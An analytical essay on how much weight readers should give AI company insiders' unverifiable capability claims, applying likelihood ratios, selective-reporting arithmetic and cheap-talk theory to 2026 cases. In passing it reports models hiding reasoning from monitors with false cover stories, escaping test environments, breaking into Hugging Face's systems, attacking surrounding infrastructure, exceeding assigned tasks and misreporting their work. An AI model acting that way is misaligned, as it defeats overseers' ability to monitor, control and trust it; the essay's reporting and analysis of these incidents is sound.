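# Unverifiable insider reports of frontier AI capabilities

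## What insiders report and what outsiders can check

An insider report is a claim about an AI system's abilities from someone who works or speaks for the company that built it. AI companies test and use their models before anyone else can, and they never release some of them, so for a while these reports are the only first-hand evidence of what the newest systems do. People disagree about how much weight to give them.

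Two claims from November 2026 reached the public in very different ways. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof. On 24 November, the news site Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources to report that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than any they have released.

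Both claims came from the same small industry, where people have plenty of reasons to talk up their work, but readers had to take only the first on trust. Mills's readers got nothing that they could run or count, so her sources' claim is testimony, which people accept, if at all, on the word of whoever makes it. Alpöge's proof is a checkable result because it came with enough material for others to test it. Alpöge published the whole argument, and within a day the groups behind Lean and its mathematical library had run it through several independent checking programs and certified it, as Mint reported in *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

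One announcement can contain both claims that outsiders can check and claims that they can't. Alpöge also wrote that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, "far outpaced me near the finish line". The code is 17 million lines long, so a machine clearly wrote much of it, but the code doesn't show who had which idea. The announcement also left out which version of Claude he used, as International Business Times noted in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. For readers who care more about AI than about prime numbers, the certified part is less interesting than the claims about Claude's role.

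### Four kinds of report

Statements about unreleased models are often the vaguest. In August 2026 Anthropic said that an internal "Model 2" showed a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks and that it had no current plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic's staff have good grounds for an opinion because they use Model 2 heavily for coding and generating data. Outsiders have only the word "noticeable" and the company's useful qualification that the jump was not the same as the one between two of its models earlier that year. Some statements are even harder to test. Before OpenAI released a model code-named Spud, its president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "big model smell", the sense that a larger model grasps what a user wants without a long explanation. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here.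 Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* quoted the remark and asked whether the new models would be mostly marketing.

A self-reported score is a benchmark result that a model's developer measured and published. For example, OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. A score on a named test is a far more definite claim than "noticeable improvement", but it depends on choices that the announcement may leave out.

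Internal findings come from a company's study of its own models and staff, such as employee surveys, counts of the code a model wrote, logs of what it did, and in-house safety tests. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached the company's own "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, as Axios reported in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

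Anonymous sources also give accounts to journalists, as in Mills's recent article. In January 2025, an Axios column reported that an AI company, which it strongly hinted was OpenAI, was about to announce "PhD-level super-agents". Futurism's *Rumors Swirl That OpenAI Is About to Reveal a "PhD-Level" Human-Tier Intelligence* (2025) discussed the column and cited a post from the week before by Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, who complained of "lots of vague AI hype" on social media. Readers could weigh Brown's remark knowing his name and job, but they can't tell whether an unnamed source worked on the model, heard about it from a colleague, or has a grievance.

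Rumours are different from insider reports, though the two often look the same online. Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis, theorised that Anthropic had already trained a model called Mythos 2. He may have guessed well, but he was guessing from outside the company.

### How a company arrives at a score

The rest of the discussion needs half a dozen terms, and most of them describe steps in producing a score.

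A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. To test a model, someone has to write a harness, the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory and sets its limits. The same model can score very differently depending on whether the harness lets it run a program and read the error message before answering or requires an immediate answer.

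Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses to answer, rather than the power used to train it. A tester can raise it by letting the model reason for longer or try again. If a model solves a certain problem in 20% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.8 to the tenth power, about 11%, so the chance of at least one success is about 89%. A report can honestly give either 20% or 89% as the model's success rate, provided it says that the 89% assumes ten tries and someone to pick out the right answer.

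Contamination is the presence of test problems or answers in a model's training data. It inflates the score because the model may reproduce a solution from that data. The usual defence is a held-out set of test problems whose solutions the benchmark's makers keep from the developers of the models under test. Without one, an outsider mostly has to accept the developer's account of what went into the training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that significant technical barriers still prevent anyone from verifying such disclosures through access to the finished model.

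Developers usually publish their scores in a system card, a document that reports the company's tests of a model and typically comes out at release. The company decides what to test and what to publish, and the card may include anecdotes as well as scores.

### What each check would take

To check an insider report, an outsider needs one or more of five things, depending on the kind of report: the model, the test problems, the harness, the raw outputs (what the model produced, before anyone scored or summarised it) and the denominator (the number of attempts, including failures).

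| Kind of report | Example | What an outsider would need | The usual obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement about an unreleased model | Anthropic on "Model 2" | The model, and test problems on which to compare it with its predecessor | Only the company has access, and it may never release the model |
| Self-reported score | OpenAI on o3 and FrontierMath | The test problems, the harness, the test-time compute and the raw outputs; the model too, for a rerun | The company publishes the number without the settings, or the problems are private |
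| Internal finding | OpenAI on Astra's "critical" threshold | The raw outputs (logs, code, survey answers), the denominator, and a definition of what the company counted | The records are confidential |
| Anonymous account | The "PhD-level super-agents" column | The source's position and access, or documents; then whatever the underlying claim needs, most often the model | The journalist protects the source |

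Access to a model helps outsiders check a company's claim only if it is the same model the company tested, and companies keep many versions. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes early work on this problem. One approach uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving a statement without revealing the data behind it. A company could then show that the model answering a customer has the same weights (the numbers that training produces) as the model an auditor examined, while keeping the weights secret. Another idea is to put a certificate of the audited system in a public registry, so that users could compare it with the system serving them.

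The number of problems a model attempted is the detail a company can most easily omit without saying anything untrue. A single spectacular success is stronger evidence of capability if the model attempted three problems than if it attempted three thousand. Anthropic did disclose one failure along with a success in an account of Claude's work on the Riemann zeta function. The company had asked Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns that function. Claude could not, but it produced a different result as a by-product. Readers often get less than this, though one disclosed failure is still not a full count of attempts.

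In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury assessed whether readers could validate 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers, using only the information released with each claim. About 13 claims (21%) passed his six-part rubric. The most common faults were ambiguous wording, an incomplete description of the test procedure and missing access to the context of the evaluation. The sample is small, the rubric is Chaudhury's own, and a claim that fails it may still be true. But these public disclosures were meant to support claims about performance and safety, and private remarks to journalists are unlikely to be easier to check.

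Ambiguous wording can prevent outsiders from checking a claim. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) listed among its facts of the spring that OpenAI and Anthropic say their most powerful coding models "are now building themselves". That could mean that the models write most lines of new code, that they choose which experiments to run, or that people are no longer involved at all. Even an outsider with access to all of a company's logs would need to know which meaning was intended before checking the claim.

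### How far a report should move a reader

Most insider reports are neither worthless nor proof, so it helps to have a way of saying how much a given report should count. Probability theory has a standard one. The likelihood ratio of a report is the probability that the report would appear if the claim were true, divided by the probability that it would appear if the claim were false. A reader starts with prior odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, as judged before the report. The report then changes them by a simple rule:

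**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 30% chance of being true. The prior odds are 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. A report then appears that was 90% likely if the claim is true and 10% likely if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 9. The posterior odds are 0.43 × 9, or about 3.86. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the new probability, 3.86 / 4.86, or about 79%.

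The ratio depends on both probabilities, and people tend to forget the second. If a report was 90% likely whether or not the claim is true, the ratio is 1 and the reader's estimate stays at 30%, however sincere the report sounds.

The starting probability matters as much. Claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong, as Maier (2026) remarks in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. A reader who gives such a claim 1% and hears a report with the same ratio of 9 should raise that to only about 8%. If a checking program accepts every correct proof and one wrong proof in ten thousand, figures assumed here for illustration, its ratio is 10,000, and a pass alone would raise the reader's probability from 1% to about 99%. The two claims of November differ because a good check can overcome a low prior, and it is hard to think of anyone whose word alone could.

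Several reports can each multiply the odds that a claim is true, but only if they are independent. Axios, in *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums*, traced how rumours about new models spread on X. A rumour may start with a leaker known as "leo", pass to a far larger account called "Chubby", and draw speculation from writers and investors until everyone on the timeline is discussing it. Someone who counts each post as independent evidence will quickly become very confident because of one original post.

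### Lie, selection and mistake

The probability that a report appears although the claim is false has three main sources, and they call for different remedies.

An insider may lie. In one clear fabrication, someone uploaded files to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and claimed they were a snapshot of Anthropic's next Mythos model in training. The numbers in the files could be regenerated from the file names, so they were most likely random, according to Kiến Thức's *Lộ diện dấu vết hai mô hình AI mới*, a Vietnamese report on that autumn's leaks. Nobody has tied the hoax to an insider. Outsiders could check this claim because it came with files, but they would have nothing to examine if an insider only made a false statement about a model on a company's servers.

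An insider may report results selectively, so that every stated fact is true but the reader still draws a false conclusion. For example, an insider may say that a model "can solve" a problem it solved in only one of five attempts, or report an improvement on "many internal tasks" without saying how the model did on the others. Selective reporting doesn't require bad faith, since people naturally pass on the results that amazed them and forget the failures.

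The speaker may also be honestly mistaken, and even eminent experts make such mistakes. In 2018 Michael Atiyah, who had won both the Fields Medal and the Abel Prize, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a lecture. In Gizmodo's *Mathematicians Skeptical of Supposed Million-Dollar Proof*, the mathematician Daniel Litt said that the proof as it stood was "incorrect, or at best far from complete". Others could find the problems because Atiyah had published his argument. When an engineer misreads an internal test or overlooks contamination in it, there may be no one else who can check the work.

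It matters in practice which of the three is largest. In the earlier example, the report was 10% likely if the claim was false. If 1 point of that 10% comes from lies, 6 from selection and 3 from mistakes, then certainty that the speaker never lies would lower the 10% to 9%, raise the ratio from 9 to 10, and raise the posterior from 79% to 81%. If the company instead ruled out selection by publishing its full record of attempts, the 10% would fall to 4% and the posterior would reach about 91%. These shares are invented, and the real ones will vary with the company and the kind of report. But wherever selection has a larger share than lies, even conclusive proof that insiders are honest would raise the posterior less than the full record of attempts would.

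## The case for giving insiders' reports weight

An AI company's staff know things about its models that outsiders can't know until the company publishes its full record of attempts. They see a new model fail as well as succeed, often for weeks or months before its release. An engineer who has given the same kind of task to three successive models can notice that the third no longer needs help, even if no benchmark measures the difference.

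Insiders can also run tests that outsiders can't. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but an outsider who knew only that score couldn't have ruled out contamination. OpenAI's staff were worried about this, so they built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, all made public that summer. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra still did far better than the company's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found two previously unknown flaws.

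A company that plans to sell a model also risks its credibility if it exaggerates what the model can do. OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and it began releasing the model on 3 September. If Astra had been ordinary, customers would have found out within a month, and fewer people would have believed OpenAI's next announcement. Elliot Glazer, a mathematician at the research group Epoch AI, similarly said that OpenAI had no reason to lie about o3's FrontierMath score.

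The threat of exposure was weaker than those dates suggest, though, because most customers couldn't test the claim that had caused the delay. OpenAI limited Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If a company never releases a model, customers can't test any claims about it.

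### The Axios report of 24 November

Mills attributed the Axios report to more than two dozen people "familiar with the internal debates" at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their newest internal models. Recent advances in reasoning, in fields from mathematics to AI research, had made the models difficult and perhaps impossible to control in internal tests. The most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them, or wrote a false "cover story" in its place. Mills wrote that the models had not yet reached the point of surpassing people in virtually every field.

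Some insiders think the control problems are fixable, while others want companies to stop training new models. People at both companies have also debated keeping future models for internal use only. Several employees told Mills that executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed pre-training, the first stage of training, for a recent model to improve security. In these statements, neither spokesperson disputed that the unreleased models are far more powerful than the released ones, but a company has little reason to deny that its next product is better. Employees also said they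 feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* noted that the article contained no response from executives to that charge.

Mills offered some public evidence. Alpöge had used an unreleased research version of Claude for his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model had helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. In July, unreleased OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. These cases make it likely that both companies had strong models they weren't selling. They don't establish how large the gap between unreleased and released models was in late November, or how well staff could control the unreleased models by then.

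Readers could not check the rest. Mills did not name the models or the tests, or say how many of the sources work at each company. Some work at neither. Mills also did not say how much "far more powerful" meant, or how many employees there were in total when citing "many employees". Two dozen people would be a small part of staffs that run to thousands. Mills did not say how many others Axios had approached, or whether any of them disagreed.

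### Statements against interest

Some of what the sources said could hurt them, which is a reason to believe it. American courts use the same idea. They normally exclude statements made outside court, but if the speaker can't testify, they make an exception for a statement so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

A report's strength as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the report if the underlying claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose staff would praise a coming model 90% of the time if it is excellent and 60% of the time if it is ordinary. Their praise has a ratio of only 1.5. Now suppose they would call for a halt to training 20% of the time if they had seen something alarming and 2% of the time if they had not. That call has a ratio of 10. Staff have something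 to lose by making that call, which makes it rarer in both cases but deters those who have seen nothing alarming much more.

Staff who want training to stop are arguing against their own projects and perhaps their own jobs. They also take a risk by talking to outsiders. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, after coming to suspect them of leaking information about model designs to an outside safety researcher. Its security team had asked them to unlock their personal phones, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI says it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information and not for raising safety concerns, which the three dispute. Whoever is right, any OpenAI employee who spoke to Mills a few weeks later had good reason to fear being fired too. Other insiders had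 already quit in protest in February 2026, as Axios' *AI+* (2026) reported, and resigning is a greater sacrifice than making an anonymous remark.

In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that the hearsay exception for statements against interest covers only the parts of a statement that damage the speaker. The same limit applies here, because Mills's sources made both damaging and harmless claims. The claim that an AI company can't control its models hurts the company, but the claim that its unreleased models are far more powerful than anything on sale doesn't. A source who is credible on the first claim may also be credible on the second, but the fact that the first is damaging doesn't establish that.

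### What OpenAI's pauses cost

Companies can act against their interests as well as speak against them. OpenAI took four such steps within two months. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained the August pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error and is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the cause of the September pause, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that it lasted 11 days.

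| What OpenAI did in 2026 | The reason it gave | The delay or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Slowed the release of Astra (7 August) | Astra might have "critical" cyber capabilities | Release began on 3 September |
| Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release (announced 18 August) | The Hugging Face break-in and the early evidence about Astra | Two weeks, and until 28 August for its largest planned run |
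| Paused training of its most capable models (September) | A research model used a configuration error to reach the internet | 11 days, ending on 1 October |
| Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra (28 September) | The model overstepped its authorisation and communicated poorly about its work | A product planned for October |

OpenAI said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It also estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. But the public could see only the missing product and the later launch. The training pauses are known only through insider reports, and OpenAI didn't say how much they cost.

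If the pauses happened as described, they are good evidence that OpenAI had safety problems, but much weaker evidence about what its models could do. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes failed to disclose what it had done, and went beyond its assigned tasks without checking back. It also did worse on two safety evaluations. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* noted that nobody had named them. A mediocre model could have all of these faults. The main hint of greater ability came from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model had improved on "laziness", its tendency to give up on hard tasks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1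 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*.

If OpenAI would have shelved a model with those faults regardless of its capability, the shelving is not evidence about capability (its likelihood ratio is 1). For a claim of high capability, the ratio might even be below 1, because a company gives up less by dropping a modest upgrade than a great one. OpenAI also had other products to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before and said more models would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

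Readers can't tell how strong a model was from the news that staff found it hard to control. There is some truth in the argument that only a capable model can deceive its monitors or escape a test environment, but OpenAI's own tests show that a stronger model doesn't always behave worse. The company took the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face break-in and used them to test whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests. Astra never tried, although it was considerably better at finding and exploiting flaws.

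OpenAI's decision to slow Astra's release is better evidence of capability, because it was based on what the model might be able to do. Still, "cannot rule out" was cautious wording that OpenAI could honestly have used about a model that later fell short of the threshold. The company didn't say that Astra met it until 1 September. The September pause is harder to interpret, because a configuration error is a weakness in the model's containment as well as a test of the model.

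Anthropic has since accepted a delay of its own. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company put off pre-training its next model until at least January, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no security incident had prompted the decision. The delay may be expensive, but it can't be evidence of what the next model can do, because Anthropic hasn't trained it yet.

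### Warnings that also sell

The argument from cost fails if a warning earns the company more than it costs. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) observed that AI companies have spent years warning that their technology could become extremely dangerous while their business grew enormously. OpenAI gave Astra's abilities as its reason for delaying the model in August, then used them to promote it in September, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that the model represented a "new capability level". The press covered the four-week delay widely, so it may have been cheap publicity, whatever OpenAI intended. The same may be true of Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from general release.

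The marketing explanation fits GPT-6.1 Astra badly. A company may profit from the idea that its product is too powerful, but it is unlikely to profit from news that the product misreports its own work. OpenAI had designed this model to handle complex tasks with less human help, so customers would have had to rely on the model's reports of what it had done. The company also confirmed the decision a day before its annual developer conference. It may have gained some credit for caution, but that credit seems unlikely to outweigh the loss of a planned product.

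Employees have mixed motives too. Those who hold shares could gain from talk of a far more powerful model but lose from talk that the company may never be able to sell it. IBTimes UK reported that Anthropic's newly listed shares fell below their offering price before the market opened on the day of Mills's article, but there is no evidence that the article caused the fall.

Sources can have political interests as well as financial ones. An alarming story helps a person who wants the government to restrict AI, and Mills's article quickly found readers in Congress. Representative Greg Casar said that the public deserved to hear from the employees directly, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to wait until the next year to act. A source can hold such views sincerely, take a real risk by speaking, and still pick out the most frightening examples.

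### Twenty-four sources and one demonstration

Two dozen sources inside one company are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they watch the same demonstrations and hear the same rumours. Suppose the sources claim that the company has a far more powerful unreleased model, and everything its staff know about it comes from a single impressive demonstration. If the claim is true, such a demonstration would take place 90% of the time. If it is false, one would still take place 30% of the time, because someone has picked the best of many attempts. An employee would repeat the claim to a journalist 80% of the time after an impressive demonstration and 5% of the time without one.

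If the claim is true, the probability that a given employee makes it is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.725. If the claim is false, the probability is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.275. The likelihood ratio is 0.725 / 0.275, or about 2.6. For n employees who all make the claim, 0.8 and 0.05 become 0.8ⁿ and 0.05ⁿ, and the probabilities of the demonstration don't change. The table compares this with the case where each employee has seen separate evidence of the same quality, for a reader who initially gives the claim a 30% probability.

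| Employees who make the claim | Ratio, separate evidence | Reader's new probability | Ratio, one shared demonstration | Reader's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 53% | 2.6 | 53% |
| 2 | 7.0 | 75% | 2.97 | 56% |
| 24 | about 13 billion | almost 100% | 3.00 | 56% |

If the insiders all saw the same demonstration, the ratio can't exceed 0.9 / 0.3, or 3, no matter how many of them report it. More reports make it nearly certain that the demonstration took place and impressed people, but they can't show how many failed attempts came before it.

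The real figure probably lies between these extremes. A mathematician and a security tester may have watched a model do different things. If the sources fell into four groups, each with its own demonstration, the ratio could reach 3 to the fourth power, or 81, and the reader's probability would be about 97%. The probability therefore depends on how many separate observations Mills's sources made, which readers don't know. Readers also can't simply count the two companies as two observations, because someone at OpenAI who watched an OpenAI model learned little about Anthropic's.

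Mills also claims that many employees are afraid, and their reliance on shared evidence weakens this claim less. Each employee knows their own opinion first-hand, even if they formed it from the same demonstration as everyone else. The article is therefore better evidence of the mood inside the companies than of what the models can do.

### A record of past claims

The ratios above are guesses, but a record of past insider claims, scored against the models that companies later released, could replace them with estimates. The compiler would record each claim when it appeared, along with the speaker's position and a definite test of whether it came true. Suppose that 40 of 50 claims came true, which is odds of 4 to 1. The reports would have a ratio of about 4 if informed outsiders would have given those claims even odds without hearing from any insider, and a ratio of 1 if they would have given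 them an 80% chance. The comparison with outsiders is needed because AI models have been improving quickly, so anyone can predict that the next one will be better.

On 10 August 2026 an unnamed source described "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers, in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), and eight days later OpenAI announced its training pause. In a record of insider reports, that would count as a success, though the claim was about concern rather than capability. A claim about the abilities of GPT-6.1 Astra could not be scored unless OpenAI released the model or let outsiders test it. The record would have the fewest scored claims about models that insiders consider too dangerous to release.

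Nobody appears to have published such a record. Chaudhury's audit comes closest, but he scored whether readers could validate public claims, not whether the claims came true. An outsider could start one without any company's help, because much of the material is public in dated articles, posts and launch announcements. Mills's report would be hard to score because it names no model and sets no date. If AI keeps improving, both companies will eventually release something far more powerful than what they sold in November 2026, whether or not the sources were right.

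## The case for discounting them: commercial incentives

Until someone compiles a record of past claims, readers have to guess how often insiders would make a claim that was false. Critics of the AI companies guess that it would be often, because the companies have a financial incentive to exaggerate. A company believed to be ahead can more easily raise investment, win customers and hire researchers, and if it is publicly traded, its share price benefits too. Companies therefore have a reason to make impressive claims about their models whether or not the claims are true. If they would make them either way, the claims are weak evidence of what the models can do.

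Hardly anyone disputes that AI companies have a commercial motive to exaggerate their models' capabilities, but people disagree about whether that motive leads them to make false claims. A company that gains from exaggerating may lose more if customers catch it or investors sue.

### Hype, investment and belief

Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told the news agency AFP in March 2025 that AI businesses have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off" (Barfield, 2025, *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really ‘coming into view’*). He thought this financial motive explained the companies' warnings as well as their boasts, because if a technology is too dangerous for anyone but its makers to operate, everyone else depends on them.

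In 2026, a critic writing for effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI, argued that readers should treat the documents released with a new model as advertising aimed at customers and investors. The critic accepted that not everything in them is false and complained mainly about commentators who repeat company figures without analysing them. One reader objected that companies selling to businesses don't usually announce that their product might be extremely dangerous, or admit mistakes that outsiders would have struggled to find. That is a good reason to doubt that the documents are pure marketing. But a company can admit its mistakes and still publish only its best benchmark results, which inflates readers' estimates of the model.

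In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI", or artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, was similarly distrustful. He said the claim gave him "Elizabeth Holmes vibes", referring to the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, who was convicted in 2022 of defrauding investors. Marcus noted that Altman walked the claim back two weeks later, as rumours of AGI spread. This suggests that the original claim was loose, and that OpenAI didn't want expectations to rise without limit, perhaps because it would have to meet them.

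Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI programme at Cambridge, gave a different explanation for the gap between the views of company leaders and sceptical academics. He told AFP that people who are very optimistic about current methods are more likely to work for the companies pursuing them. If he is right, insiders would make many of the same claims with no money at stake, and readers should still discount those claims as honest mistakes. If former employees who have sold their shares are as optimistic as they were at the company, money probably wasn't the main cause.

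### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, the day before Alpöge posted his proof of the Riemann hypothesis and five days before Mills's article. The company raised $81.3 billion, the most ever raised in an initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX had set the previous record of $75 billion in June.

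Buyers in Anthropic's offering paid $83 a share. Trading opened at $111.50 and reached $114.99, but the price fell to about $95 by 2:20 that afternoon. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported that the company was worth around $1.5 trillion at the offer price, counting employees' stock options and restricted shares. Nearly all the shares sold were new, so about $79.4 billion of the proceeds went to Anthropic and the rest to existing shareholders. The company set aside up to 20% of the offering for individual investors, according to Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*.

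These figures imply about 18 billion shares, so each $1 rise in the share price adds about $18 billion to the company's value. The drop from the day's high to the mid-afternoon price cut that value by about $360 billion. CBS News quoted a comment attributing the volatility partly to "wildly different opinions" about the company's profitability. When opinion can help move the company's value that much in an afternoon, a report that improves opinion is worth a lot to shareholders, including staff.

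Readers can't conclude that anyone exaggerated just because there was a lot to gain. For example, the timing of Alpöge's proof was convenient for a newly listed company, but the programs that checked it would have rejected a faulty proof regardless of the timing.

### What a motive does to the likelihood ratio

In the running example, a report that is 90% likely if a claim is true and 10% likely if it is false has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises a reader's estimate from 30% to 79%. If the speaker has a commercial motive and would make the report 60% of the time even if the claim is false, the ratio falls to 0.90 / 0.60, or 1.5, and the estimate rises only to about 39%. If the speaker would always make the report, whether or not the claim is true, the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 30%.

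| Chance of the report if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Ratio | Reader's probability after the report | Reader's probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 79% | 5% |
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 39% | 10% |
| 100% | 60% | 1.67 | 42% | 0% |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 30% | The speaker is never silent |

A motive to exaggerate makes a report less informative, but it doesn't make the claim less likely to be true than it was before the report. Companies advertise excellent products as well as poor ones. If a speaker is at least as likely to make a claim when it is true as when it is false, a reader who gave it a 30% chance beforehand should still give it at least 30%. A reader needs another reason, such as a low prior, to conclude that the claim is probably false.

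When the speaker is this eager to report, silence is stronger evidence than a report. In the second row, the speaker stays silent 10% of the time if the claim is true and 40% of the time if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 0.25. Silence therefore lowers the reader's estimate by 20 points, while a report raises it by only 9. In the third row, a company with a true claim would always report it, so silence proves the claim false.

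Readers can draw conclusions from a company's silence only if they know that the company had an occasion to speak. If a company has published a score on the same benchmark for five models in a row and omits it for the sixth, the omission is suspicious. But outsiders don't notice silence about a model they have never heard of. American law also restricts how companies promote themselves around a share offering, so silence in those months may only mean that a company was following legal advice.

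### The best of eight runs

Selective reporting can inflate a score by an easily calculated amount. Suppose a model's true score on a benchmark, its average over a very large number of runs, is 60%. Single runs vary by chance, with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread) of 3 points, which is roughly what we would expect on a test of 250 questions if the model has a 60% chance of getting each one right. The company runs the test eight times and publishes the best result.

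Each of the eight runs has about a 50% chance of scoring above the model's true score. If the runs are independent, the chance that none does is 0.4%, so a company that publishes the best run is almost certain to publish a score that is too high. If the scores also follow a bell curve, the expected excess is a multiple of the standard deviation that depends only on the number of runs. For eight runs the multiple is 1.42, so a standard deviation of 3 points gives an expected excess of about 4.3 points. The company can expect to publish about 64% for a model whose true score is 60%. The expected excess would be 1.7 points for the best of two runs and 7.5 points for the best of a hundred.

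Nobody in this example has lied, since the model did score 64% once. The staff may not even think they selected a result. They may have tried eight versions of the prompt, kept the one that worked best and regarded the other seven as early drafts. The gain is entirely luck if the prompts are equally good, and partly real if one is better than the rest.

Readers can recover a fair estimate by subtracting 4.3 points if they know that the company made eight runs. Otherwise, they may compare the 64% with a rival's single run and conclude that the company's model is clearly ahead when the two are equally good.

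### What a company can convey when nobody can check

Economists have worked out how much a speaker with a stake in the outcome can tell a listener who understands the speaker's motives. They use the term "cheap talk" for a message that takes no money or effort to send and that the listener can't verify. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender who knows something a receiver doesn't and sends a message, after which the receiver takes an action that affects both. They found that the sender always reports coarsely, dividing the range of possible facts into intervals and revealing only which interval contains the truth. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected errors in the published proof that such outcomes exist and confirmed the theorem.

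A standard example from this theory can be applied to a company and its model. The model's quality is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. Readers want to rate the model at its true quality, and the company wants a rating 10 points too high. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the actual rating and the one it wants.

Exact scores can't stay informative here. If readers believed them, a company whose model rates 50 out of 100 would announce 60. Readers would learn to subtract 10, the company would learn to add 20, and the numbers would soon be meaningless. Two vague words can stay informative, however. Suppose the company calls its model "modest" below 30 and "impressive" above 30, and readers assume the middle of each range, 15 or 65. A company whose model is exactly 30 wants a rating of 40, which is 25 points from both, so it doesn't care which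 word it uses. Below 30 the company prefers a rating of 15, and above 30 it prefers 65, so it has no reason to use the wrong word.

"Impressive" is therefore believable, but it covers everything from 30 to 100. Up to seven grades of praise could carry information if the company wanted to exaggerate by only 1 point, but no words could if it wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more. Crawford and Sobel showed more generally that, under certain assumptions, messages carry more information when the two sides' interests are closer. It therefore matters whether a company wants the highest rating it can get or, as Altman's retreat suggests, only a somewhat generous one.

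Promises can also be weak evidence of intent. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic "will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times. He may well have meant it, but a chief executive who expected to bend would have had reason to publish the same sentence, and nobody could check the promise that day.

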